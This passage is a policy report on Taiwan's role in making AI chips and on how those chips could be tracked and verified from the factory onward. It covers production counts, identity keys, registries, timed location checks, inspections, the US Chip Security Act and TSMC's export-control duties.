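# Taiwan's domestic politics and the prospects for tracking and verifying AI chips where they are made

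## Why does tracking AI chips involve Taiwan?

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the computing hardware it needs. That hardware is mostly AI chips, which are processors built to train and run large AI models. The best known are data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia. Several compute governance proposals involve keeping count of these chips from the moment a factory finishes them. Most of the factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as one of its provinces.

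### Why watch the hardware

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who holds a copy can make another, but a chip is a physical object. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for compute governance on this difference. It names four properties that help a regulator. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Hardware is excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, while nobody can recall a leaked file. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, very few companies make it, which makes the other three properties easier to use. In the paper's comparison, compute rates "high" on all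 four properties, while data and algorithms rate "high" on none.

One precedent for regulating the ingredients of a dangerous technology is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemical precursors as well as the weapons made from them. But Sastry and colleagues caution that regulating AI through hardware has limits. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given result, some specialized models could be dangerous with very little of it, and a trained model runs on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Monitoring could also expose private data or trade secrets. They disagree with one another about which measures would be a good idea.

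Tracking AI chips should begin at the factory mainly because people lose sight of them after the sale, even though the finished chips end up in large, fairly visible buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) discusses a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The buildings it had identified held only 15 percent of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers would surely do better. Even so, the chips without a known owner number between hundreds of thousands and millions.

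Monitoring production would mean watching fewer than 20 factories, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends monitoring much the same steps, along with memory production. Such schemes usually include a chip registry, which records each chip's identity and owner from manufacture onward.

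### One chip, from design to data center

Nvidia, which sells GPUs for training large models, designs them in the United States but owns no factory that could make them. It had 93.3 percent of the market for discrete GPUs in 2024, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung 2026), a compendium of industry statistics. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and wants to impress readers with the island, but most of the numbers come from market researchers and from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI).

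Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), but Nvidia's annual report also lists Samsung of South Korea, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes. In a chip factory, or fab, machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The industry sorts its manufacturing processes into generations, called nodes, and labels them in nanometers (nm). The labels no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. According to the OECD, AI accelerators are made at 3 to 5 nm. To work at 5 nm or below, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells.

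The die that comes off the wafer is a bare piece of silicon that cannot yet do much. It needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies and has to sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, supply an estimated 80 to 90 percent of it. Micron, an American company, is the third large producer and makes part of its supply in Taiwan.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one working AI chip. TSMC does this too, with a technology it calls CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. TSMC has not had enough packaging capacity to meet demand. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, describes how some of the work, such as testing dies and mounting packages on their substrates, goes to ASE because of the shortfall. ASE is also Taiwanese and is the largest packaging and testing firm in the world.

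The Taiwanese companies Foxconn (formally Hon Hai), Quanta and Wistron then build the chips into servers, putting the chips on boards and the boards into racks. TVBS News reported that Foxconn alone had roughly 40 percent of the world market for AI servers in early 2026. The end customers are the big cloud companies, including Google, Amazon's AWS, Meta and Microsoft, according to the trade magazine AEI.

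So a chip designed in the United States, which may well end up in an American data center, passes through Taiwanese companies three times along the way. In its industry review *當前台灣產業發展之探討* (2026), Taiwan's central bank attributes Taiwan's position as a hardware hub for AI to more than half a century of government policy, industrial clustering and technical work by companies, beginning in the 1970s.

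### How much of it happens in Taiwan

Published estimates of Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip fabrication range from 56 to 97 percent, mostly because they define "leading-edge" differently. The market researcher TrendForce counts chips made at 16 nm or better as "advanced", because transistor design changes at about that point. A stricter cutoff raises Taiwan's share. In TrendForce's figures for 2023, which appear in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*, Taiwan had 68 percent of capacity at 16/14 nm and better, and nearly 80 percent at 7 nm and better. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* cites an even higher figure from the US International Trade Commission and adds that estimates vary.

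| What the estimate covers | Taiwan's share | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High-end chips", without a definition | 97% | January 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in Tung |
| Logic chips below 10 nm | about 92% | 2023 | US International Trade Commission, in Liu |
| Capacity at 7 nm and better | nearly 80% | 2023 | TrendForce, in I-Connect007 |
| Capacity at 16 nm and better | 68%, falling to 56% | 2021, and a forecast for 2030 | TrendForce, in Tung |
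| Capacity at 2 to 6 nm | 61% | forecast for 2029 | ITRI, in Tung |

Estimates would still differ somewhat if everyone used the same definition, because the OECD points out that there seems to be no consistent breakdown of capacity by node within each fab, so analysts have to estimate it. ITRI also assumes in its forecasts that companies will open the plants they have announced on schedule and at full capacity, but Tung observes that Intel and Samsung have already had to adjust their timetables in the United States and Europe. If more of those plants are delayed, Taiwan's share in 2029 will be higher than 61 percent.

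None of the figures in the table is a count of AI chips. The capacity estimates include plants that make phone processors and Intel's lines for its own computer processors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts TSMC's share of the advanced logic for AI chips at around 90 percent. That is probably the most useful single number for thinking about tracking, but similar figures have circulated for years, and Sastry and colleagues used one based on the 2020 foundry market. It is also a share for the company rather than for Taiwan, and since late 2024 TSMC has made some 4 nm chips for Nvidia in Arizona.

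Most packaging of AI chips happens in TSMC's own plants. At the end of 2025, according to the table that Tung reproduces, TSMC had seven advanced packaging sites, all in Taiwan. A die made in Arizona that needed TSMC's own packaging therefore still had to be shipped to Taiwan. The most commonly cited packaging statistic largely leaves these plants out. ITRI gives Taiwan 49 percent of the world's packaging and testing in 2024, but that figure covers chips of every kind and mainly counts contract firms such as ASE.

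Server assembly is the hardest of the three to measure. Business Sweden's *Taiwan's Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm*, an undated brief that cites forecasts for 2026, credits Taiwan with over 90 percent of AI servers and about 80 percent of all servers. It names Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn, which suggests that the figure covers Taiwanese companies wherever they build. Their production sites are in Taiwan, China, the United States, Southeast Asia and Mexico (Taipei Times, 2026), so the island's own share must be lower than 90 percent, perhaps much lower.

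Taiwan still exports a large amount of computing equipment. It exported goods worth $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of that, according to Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* That is about $192 billion of equipment, though the category includes ordinary computers as well as AI servers. More of the assembly is likely to leave Taiwan, but an analyst in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) expects GPU board production to stay.

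The distinction between Taiwanese companies and Taiwan itself matters more for tracking than for most purposes, because placing an inspector in a plant, or requiring a record of each unit that leaves it, takes the consent of the government where the plant is located. Taiwan's government cannot give that consent for a Foxconn plant in Mexico, even if it has some influence over the parent company. Judged by where the plants are, Taiwan's position is strongest in advanced packaging, nearly as strong in fabrication, and weakest in server assembly.

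### Who decides in Taiwan

Taiwan's voters directly elect the president, currently Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The president appoints the premier, now Cho Jung-tai, who leads the cabinet, the Executive Yuan. The DPP has no majority in the parliament, the Legislative Yuan, which passes laws and budgets. Within the cabinet, the Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA), under Kung Ming-hsin, runs export controls and reviews investment abroad, so a proposal to track chips would probably go there first.

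When these politicians talk about chips in public, they mostly talk about supply. At the SEMICON trade show in Taipei in September 2026, Cho said that Taiwan would remain at the center of the industry's growth (Focus Taiwan, *Premier highlights Taiwan's key role in global AI development*, 2026). Lai said at the same show that Taiwan had supplied the world reliably and "kept its promises", on a foundation of democracy and the rule of law (Taipei Times, *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says*, 2026). The United States wants more of the manufacturing for itself, and the chairman of Foxconn has advised companies to "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan" (AsiaOne, *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure*, 2026). Every decision about the factories also has a military side because of the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters a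 Chinese attack.

Taiwan could track AI chips on its own soil and at its own ports, while they are still in few enough places to count. Much of any tracking scheme would be outside its control, whatever its politicians wanted. Nvidia decides which circuits go into its chips, and the US government already applies its export rules to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Once a server is in a data center in Texas or Malaysia, the authorities there can inspect it, but Taiwan cannot. The technical literature covers little of Taiwan's part. Koopmanschap and Barten find that monitoring production is feasible, but state that they have not assessed "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions". For Taiwan, those frictions raise the questions of which decisions about tracking belong to it and what its politics would let it decide.

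## Which parts of a tracking scheme depend on the factory?

Smugglers usually divert AI chips after the chips leave the factory. A chip may go from a server maker to a distributor and then a reseller before it reaches the company that will use it. Each sale is a chance to divert it, as Jacob Feldgoise, who studies the problem at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

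Chip tracking means any method of knowing where a chip is or who holds it after it is made. Some methods need data that only the factory has, while others need only a software update, which the chip's designer can send years after the chip left Taiwan.

### Counting what the factory makes

The simplest scheme would ask factories to report counts. For each chip design, the foundry would report how many wafers it processed, how many working dies they yielded and where it sent the dies. The packaging plant would report how many dies arrived and how many finished chips left. For Nvidia's chips, TSMC would file most of both reports. This reporting would need no new technology, because fabs already track every batch of wafers through production for quality control, but it would give a government or an outside inspector access to the records.

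A count of wafers does not give a count of chips, because some dies on every wafer are defective. The share that works is the yield, and a small uncertainty about it hides a surprising number of chips. Take a standard wafer, 300 mm across, and a die of 814 square millimeters, about the size of the one in Nvidia's H100 data-center GPU. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter *d*, when each die has area *S*, is

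N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. These numbers give 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer.

Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 such wafers, which carry about 630,000 dies. An inspector knows the exact number of wafers but can only place the yield between 60 and 65 percent. The foundry then has between 378,000 and 409,500 working dies, and the inspector cannot tell whether the 31,500 in between exist. (The yields are illustrative; any five-point range gives the same gap.) In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described large smuggled shipments of 10,000 GPUs, and three of those would fit in the gap. Some newer Nvidia chips join two large dies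 in one package, which would halve the number of finished chips involved, but TSMC makes far more than 10,000 wafers of AI chips a year.

Inspectors could narrow the range by counting chips at packaging, after the plant has tested the dies and thrown out most of the bad ones. They could also check the count against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, because each GPU model uses a fixed number of memory stacks. But some chips still fail during packaging, and a plant could report a good chip as scrap. Even with an accurate total, inspectors would know only that some chips were missing. To know which ones, they would need each chip to have its own identity.

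Production reporting is also a bigger imposition on TSMC than any other mechanism except inspections inside the plant. Foundries guard their yields because a competitor or customer who knew them could work out what each chip costs to make. A scheme could limit disclosure to one regulator bound to secrecy, but TSMC would still have to trust that regulator.

Little besides the foundry's records would help, however, when a company has its own chips made through a front company. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC this way, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a publication of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. A tracking feature in Nvidia's chips would have been useless, because Nvidia had not designed these chips, and a company that hides behind a front has no reason to put a tracker in its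 own product. Only the foundry, or somebody with access to its records, could have noticed while the chips were still in Taiwan. US rules now require foundries to check such customers.

### Giving each chip an identity

A cryptographic key can identify a chip and is much harder to copy than a serial number, which anyone can put on another chip. The chip holds a secret number, the private key, which never leaves it, and the designer keeps a matching public key. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs that number with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. A counterfeit with the right serial number but without the private key cannot produce a valid signature.

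This part of the technology is already on the market. Grunewald told Transformer that modern GPUs can "cryptographically attest to their identity". James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, cited Nvidia's documentation as evidence that the company's processors already contain the key that location checks would use.

Chip companies generally write keys of this kind into tiny one-time fuses while they test the chip electrically, at the foundry, the packaging plant or a testing contractor. The plant supplies the test station, and the designer decides what goes into the fuses and keeps the list of keys. If a government required a key in every AI chip, not much would change at TSMC. An outsider who did not trust the designer would also want assurance that every chip had received exactly one key and that the designer's list was complete. That would require an observer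 during testing, or at least a comparison of the list with the plant's own production count.

The identities become useful once somebody keeps a chip registry. The registry is an ordinary database in which the designer or the packaging plant makes the first entry, and each later seller and owner reports when the chip changes hands. Getting a small reseller in a third country to report honestly is harder than building the database. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a central registry with location checks, which makes sense because a chip's location is of little use to a regulator who does not know where the chip is supposed to be.

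Nvidia could start such a registry now from its sales records, without asking anyone in Taiwan. It would cover only Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would decide how complete to make it.

### Timing a signal

Location verification by timed signals relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. CSET calls it "ping-based" and IAPS calls it "delay-based", but the method is the same. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *D* to the chip satisfies

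D ≤ v × t / 2

Light in a vacuum travels 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. Light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, in case part of the route is not fiber.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after querying it. The chip is then at most 900 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 km away, and a signal would need at least 12.7 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip cannot be in China. This method shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle, but that is often enough for export controls.

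Busy networks, routers and indirect cable routes delay a chip's answer, which can make the chip look farther away than it is. A distant chip cannot look close as long as nobody else can sign on its behalf. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only a reason to try again or send an inspector. Taiwan would be a harder case than Malaysia because parts of the Chinese coast lie less than 200 km from Taipei. To rule those areas out, a server in Taipei would have to get its answer in little more than a millisecond, and landmarks would have to be close to the data centers they check.

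Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer notes. IAPS considers timed checks much harder to falsify. An industry source in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variant in which neighboring systems keep confirming one another's presence. These checks do not reveal where the group is, but a smuggler would have to move all of it together.

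None of this involves the foundry. The designer writes the software, someone runs the landmark servers, and the data center lets its chips respond to them. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the communication hardware, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. Such an update could also reach chips that have already left Taiwan, which a change at the factory could not do.

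Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 with ordinary rented cloud servers. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that introducing it systematically might take as little as six months. The cost estimates differ somewhat, but both are tiny compared with the price of the chips. IAPS expects a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer also attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting existing cloud servers might account for some of the difference.

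Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 guide from IAPS, that timed checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or warehoused. A chip can't respond to a check while it is in a crate or if its owner keeps it off the network. With a registry, the regulator knows the date by which the chip should have come online, so a missing response can at least serve as a clue.

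### Signals and inspectors together

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise published with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in September 2026, compares timed signals with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and other electronic ways of locating a chip. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some on verifiability or accuracy too.

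The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections never found more per dollar than timed signals. Signals also scale better as the number of chips grows, because a server can check them without anyone traveling to each site. But the cost comparison comes from a model, and nobody has yet run either method on a large population of chips that smugglers were actively trying to hide.

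CSET recommends using both, with signals to produce leads and inspectors to follow them up. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more guarded than IAPS's estimate. It also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, so it would produce better leads and raise smugglers' costs but not end smuggling. CSET proposes letting companies choose their own methods at first, while regulators learn what works. It says one body should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and a certified third party should run the servers so that no company checks itself. Foundries are not among the candidates for the central role, which are the chip designers, a trusted third party and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

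Inspection after the sale is the oldest of these methods, and BIS already sends officials abroad to check on buyers. Avellar finds on-site visits effective but labor-intensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less but are easier to stage. Because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, Avellar would also let exporters or accredited private auditors do some of the checking, although no accreditation system exists yet.

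A registry would make the visits less work, because inspectors could pick chips at random from its list of identities and ask to see them. Without one, they would have to count everything in the building and still would not know what the count should be. If 5 percent of the listed chips have gone missing, the probability that 59 random picks all turn up is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent. Checking 59 chips would therefore reveal the shortage about 19 times out of 20, whether the building holds 5,000 chips or 50,000. Finding a 1 percent shortage with the same confidence takes about 300 picks.

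Taiwan has no part in data center inspections unless the data center is Taiwanese. But an inspector at a fab or packaging plant would be checking the production count itself, and would need access to buildings where TSMC keeps its own secrets and those of its customers. Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status would also complicate inspections under a treaty.

### Features that limit or report use

Hardware verification uses a chip's features or production records to prove facts about it. In principle, those facts can include how the chip is being used, which its location does not reveal. An AI chip could sign a statement about the software running on it, or it could run at full speed only with a permission that somebody renews every few months.

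Chips can already do a little of this. Recent data-center GPUs can sign a report about their own firmware and settings, so a customer who rents one can check that nobody has tampered with it. Proving that a chip took no part in training a model above a certain size is much harder. It would involve thousands of chips and a great deal of private data, and it remains a research problem. Avellar, who considers only methods that could be ready in about a year, suggests that exporters verify use without relying on the hardware, by comparing what a customer declares with corporate records and other public information about its business.

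New circuits would take longer than new firmware. Critics of the tracking proposals argue in Transformer that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. The designer would do nearly all of that work. TSMC would manufacture the new version like any other design, without needing to know what the added circuit was for. It would have a further role only if outsiders demanded evidence that the finished chip matched the design they had approved. TSMC has production files that could help show this, but it keeps them confidential for its customers.

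The political obstacles are greater than the engineering ones. Nvidia has publicly rejected "kill switches" and hidden access in its chips. Chinese authorities have raised questions about the security of its products, and the company worries that foreign buyers will look elsewhere. Location checks require neither kill switches nor hidden access, but buyers may not care about the difference.

### What the US Chip Security Act would require

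The US Chip Security Act would write some of these methods into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and House members including Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced a companion bill. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

Under that text, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center AI chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one. Chips in the United States would be exempt. The requirement would cover re-exports, which US export law defines as shipments from one foreign country to another, so it could apply to a GPU shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia if US export controls cover that GPU.

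Commerce could accept any of several mechanisms:

- audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States or from another that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed location checks through a trusted server;
- other methods that would show with "significant confidence" that nobody had diverted the chip.

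The rules could differ by region and by company. An American cloud company that runs its own data center abroad might satisfy them with statements alone, without its chips ever having to respond to a signal. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Rep. Huizenga's office, defined a mechanism only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure, so the later text spells out more options that require no change to the chip.

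Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the mechanism requirements to companies that fabricate chips but don't design them, or to mandate location features that need physical changes to hardware. As a foundry, TSMC would have no duty to add a tracker. A separate clause would let Commerce record each exported chip's location and end user, and require information for that record from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture or sale, including foundries such as TSMC.

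Commerce can decide whether to keep such a record. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants it to be compulsory, because the records would help to enforce export controls now and could help to verify a treaty later. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the post usefully compares the original bill with the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. The later version extends the deadline for the first requirements from 180 days to a year, and the deadline for a review of stronger mechanisms from one year to two. Commerce would no longer have to require the stronger mechanisms, and if it chose to, it could then take up to two more years. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner could have time to prepare.

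The June amendment is looser still. The March version called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, but under the June version the rule "may include" one. If the law took effect in December 2026, the first requirements under the June timetable would be due in December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. The later review could involve the factory, since it provides for research on tracing materials and data across a product's life. Commerce could also waive all the requirements if it found that they burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules.

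The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they won't end up with the Chinese military. By July, the bill's backers were trying to attach it and two other export measures to the defense bill, and Beijing was denouncing all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

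In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defense package, and Bloomberg expected the package's text within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

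Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in one is very likely to become law. This measure was not yet law in early December, and its final wording could differ from Huizenga's. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to get a similar export measure removed from that year's defense bill.

### Could companies actually comply?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of his MIT Technology Review interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives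 never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Foster is a cosponsor recalling a private conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But the demonstration on H100 chips supports it, and Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software. Both make it hard to argue that a timed check is technically impossible. The association has a better case when it calls the check "untested", because a demonstration does not show that a system would work across millions of chips whose owners may want to deceive it. CSET's proposal for a trial period with several methods would meet that objection while keeping the requirement.

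Supporters sometimes overstate their case too. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's reply to critics, states that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the bill may be read as directing Commerce to require features that hinder a chip's functioning or meaningfully undermine its security, but the clause does not ban such features.

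### What needs Taiwan and what does not

The mechanisms ask very different things of the plants in Taiwan.

| Mechanism | Who has to act | What it needs from plants in Taiwan | Could a US designer add it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production reporting | Foundry and packager | Wafer counts, yields, shipments | No |
| Inspection of fabs and packaging plants | Inspectors and plant owners | Access to buildings and records | No |
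| Identity key | Designer, with whoever tests the chip | A step during testing | Yes, through its ordinary contracts |
| Chip registry | Designer, sellers and owners | Production records, if it is to be complete | Only for its own chips |
| Timed location checks | Designer, server operators, data centers | Nothing | Yes, if data centers let the chips answer |
| Inspection of data centers | Inspectors, owners, host governments | Nothing | No, but Taiwan is not needed either |
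| Features that limit or report use | Designer | Manufacture of any new design | Yes, usually after a redesign |

The US government could do most of this without Taiwan's help, at least for its present purpose of keeping American-designed chips out of China. It can order Nvidia to update its chips and list its customers. Taiwan could not easily stop that even if it wanted to, because the work happens in Nvidia's software and in data centers elsewhere.

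The less a regulator trusts the chip designer, the stronger the case for involving the factory. The US government has legal power over Nvidia and can punish it for a false list. A government without that power, or one that suspected the United States of holding back chips for itself, would have little reason to accept a registry compiled by an American company. It would want an independent count of the chips, which for most AI chips has to come from plants in Taiwan. The same applies when the designer is evading the rules, as in the Huawei case. In both situations, a regulator would need TSMC's production records or access to its plants, and Taiwan's government would have a say in whether the regulator got them.

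## What does TSMC already have to check, and who makes it do so?

TSMC already has to vet some of its customers and report some of its sales to the US government, not to Taiwan's. US export rules require it to establish who designed an advanced chip, or roughly how many transistors the finished product contains, before it ships the chip without a license. For some designers, it must also report every quarter how many chips it sold. The United States introduced most of these duties in January 2025, after Huawei had obtained dies from TSMC through another company's orders.

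### How American law reaches a fab in Taiwan

A country's export controls normally cover goods that leave that country. A chip that TSMC makes in Hsinchu and ships to Malaysia never passes through the United States, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) can still put it under American law because of how TSMC made it.

American export controls can cover a chip made abroad if it is the "direct product" of controlled American technology or software, such as the programs used to lay out its circuits. They can also cover a chip if the plant that made it is such a product, or has a major component, such as a machine, that is. Advanced fabs everywhere use machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so TSMC's advanced chips are covered even if the customer and the design software are not American. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures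 for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the regulation behind most of TSMC's current duties, calls it "extremely challenging" to exceed the performance limits for AI chips without American technology, software and tools.

Whether TSMC needs a license for a chip that falls under the FDPR depends on what the chip can do, where it is going and who will receive it. BIS began applying the rule to AI chips bound for China in October 2022 and has widened it several times. The version for advanced computing chips now covers destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations also cover transfers within a single foreign country, so American law can apply when TSMC hands a wafer to a packaging firm in Taiwan.

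BIS can penalize foreign companies that break these rules. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for selling Huawei $72 million of controlled goods and software (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). TSMC risks more than a fine, because it depends on American suppliers to maintain its machines and on customers in North America, who brought in about 70 percent of its revenue in 2024.

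### How a TSMC die got into a Huawei processor

Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020, so TSMC could not knowingly make advanced chips for it. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made dies that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered as its own products, but the dies ended up with Huawei. In a letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), put the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million. That is around 0.3 percent of TSMC's revenue over those two years, which was about $160 billion.

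An outside firm, not TSMC, discovered the diversion. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and alerted the US Commerce Department, while Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. Moolenaar adds in his letter that TSMC dies also went into the newer Ascend 910C, and that TSMC has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

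Within weeks, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nm or better, Reuters reported in November 2024. Commerce sent the order by letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company without first publishing a regulation. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to its Entity List (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). Anyone sending a listed company goods covered by US controls needs a license.

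TSMC's own penalty is still unsettled. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more, and sixteen months later Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty "potential". US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion for TSMC's $500 million in transactions. The reported figure may therefore reflect the legal maximum rather than a prediction of what TSMC will pay. Bosch paid half the value of the sales involved, and the same ratio would cost TSMC about $250 million, although penalties also depend on how a company behaved.

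### The presumption about advanced chips

Until 2025, foundries worked from a list of warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. One was an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry had to look into any such order, whatever the customer claimed about the chip's performance.

BIS gives several reasons why this was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and hire another company to package it into something more powerful. Even when the foundry did the packaging, its contract might forbid it to analyze the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from that file in any case.

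The regulation of January 2025, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, requires a foundry or packaging company to presume that any logic chip made at a cutoff node or a more advanced one is a restricted AI chip. Moolenaar's letter gives the cutoff as 16/14 nm. The company needs a license to ship the chip unless it can overcome the presumption. Because the cutoff covers many phone, car and network processors, BIS provided three ways to ship ordinary chips without a license.

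| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved, or one that meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer | The chip is below the performance limits |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China and certain other countries | The transistor count is below the limit |
| Packaging by an approved company | The packaging company | The transistor count is below the limit |

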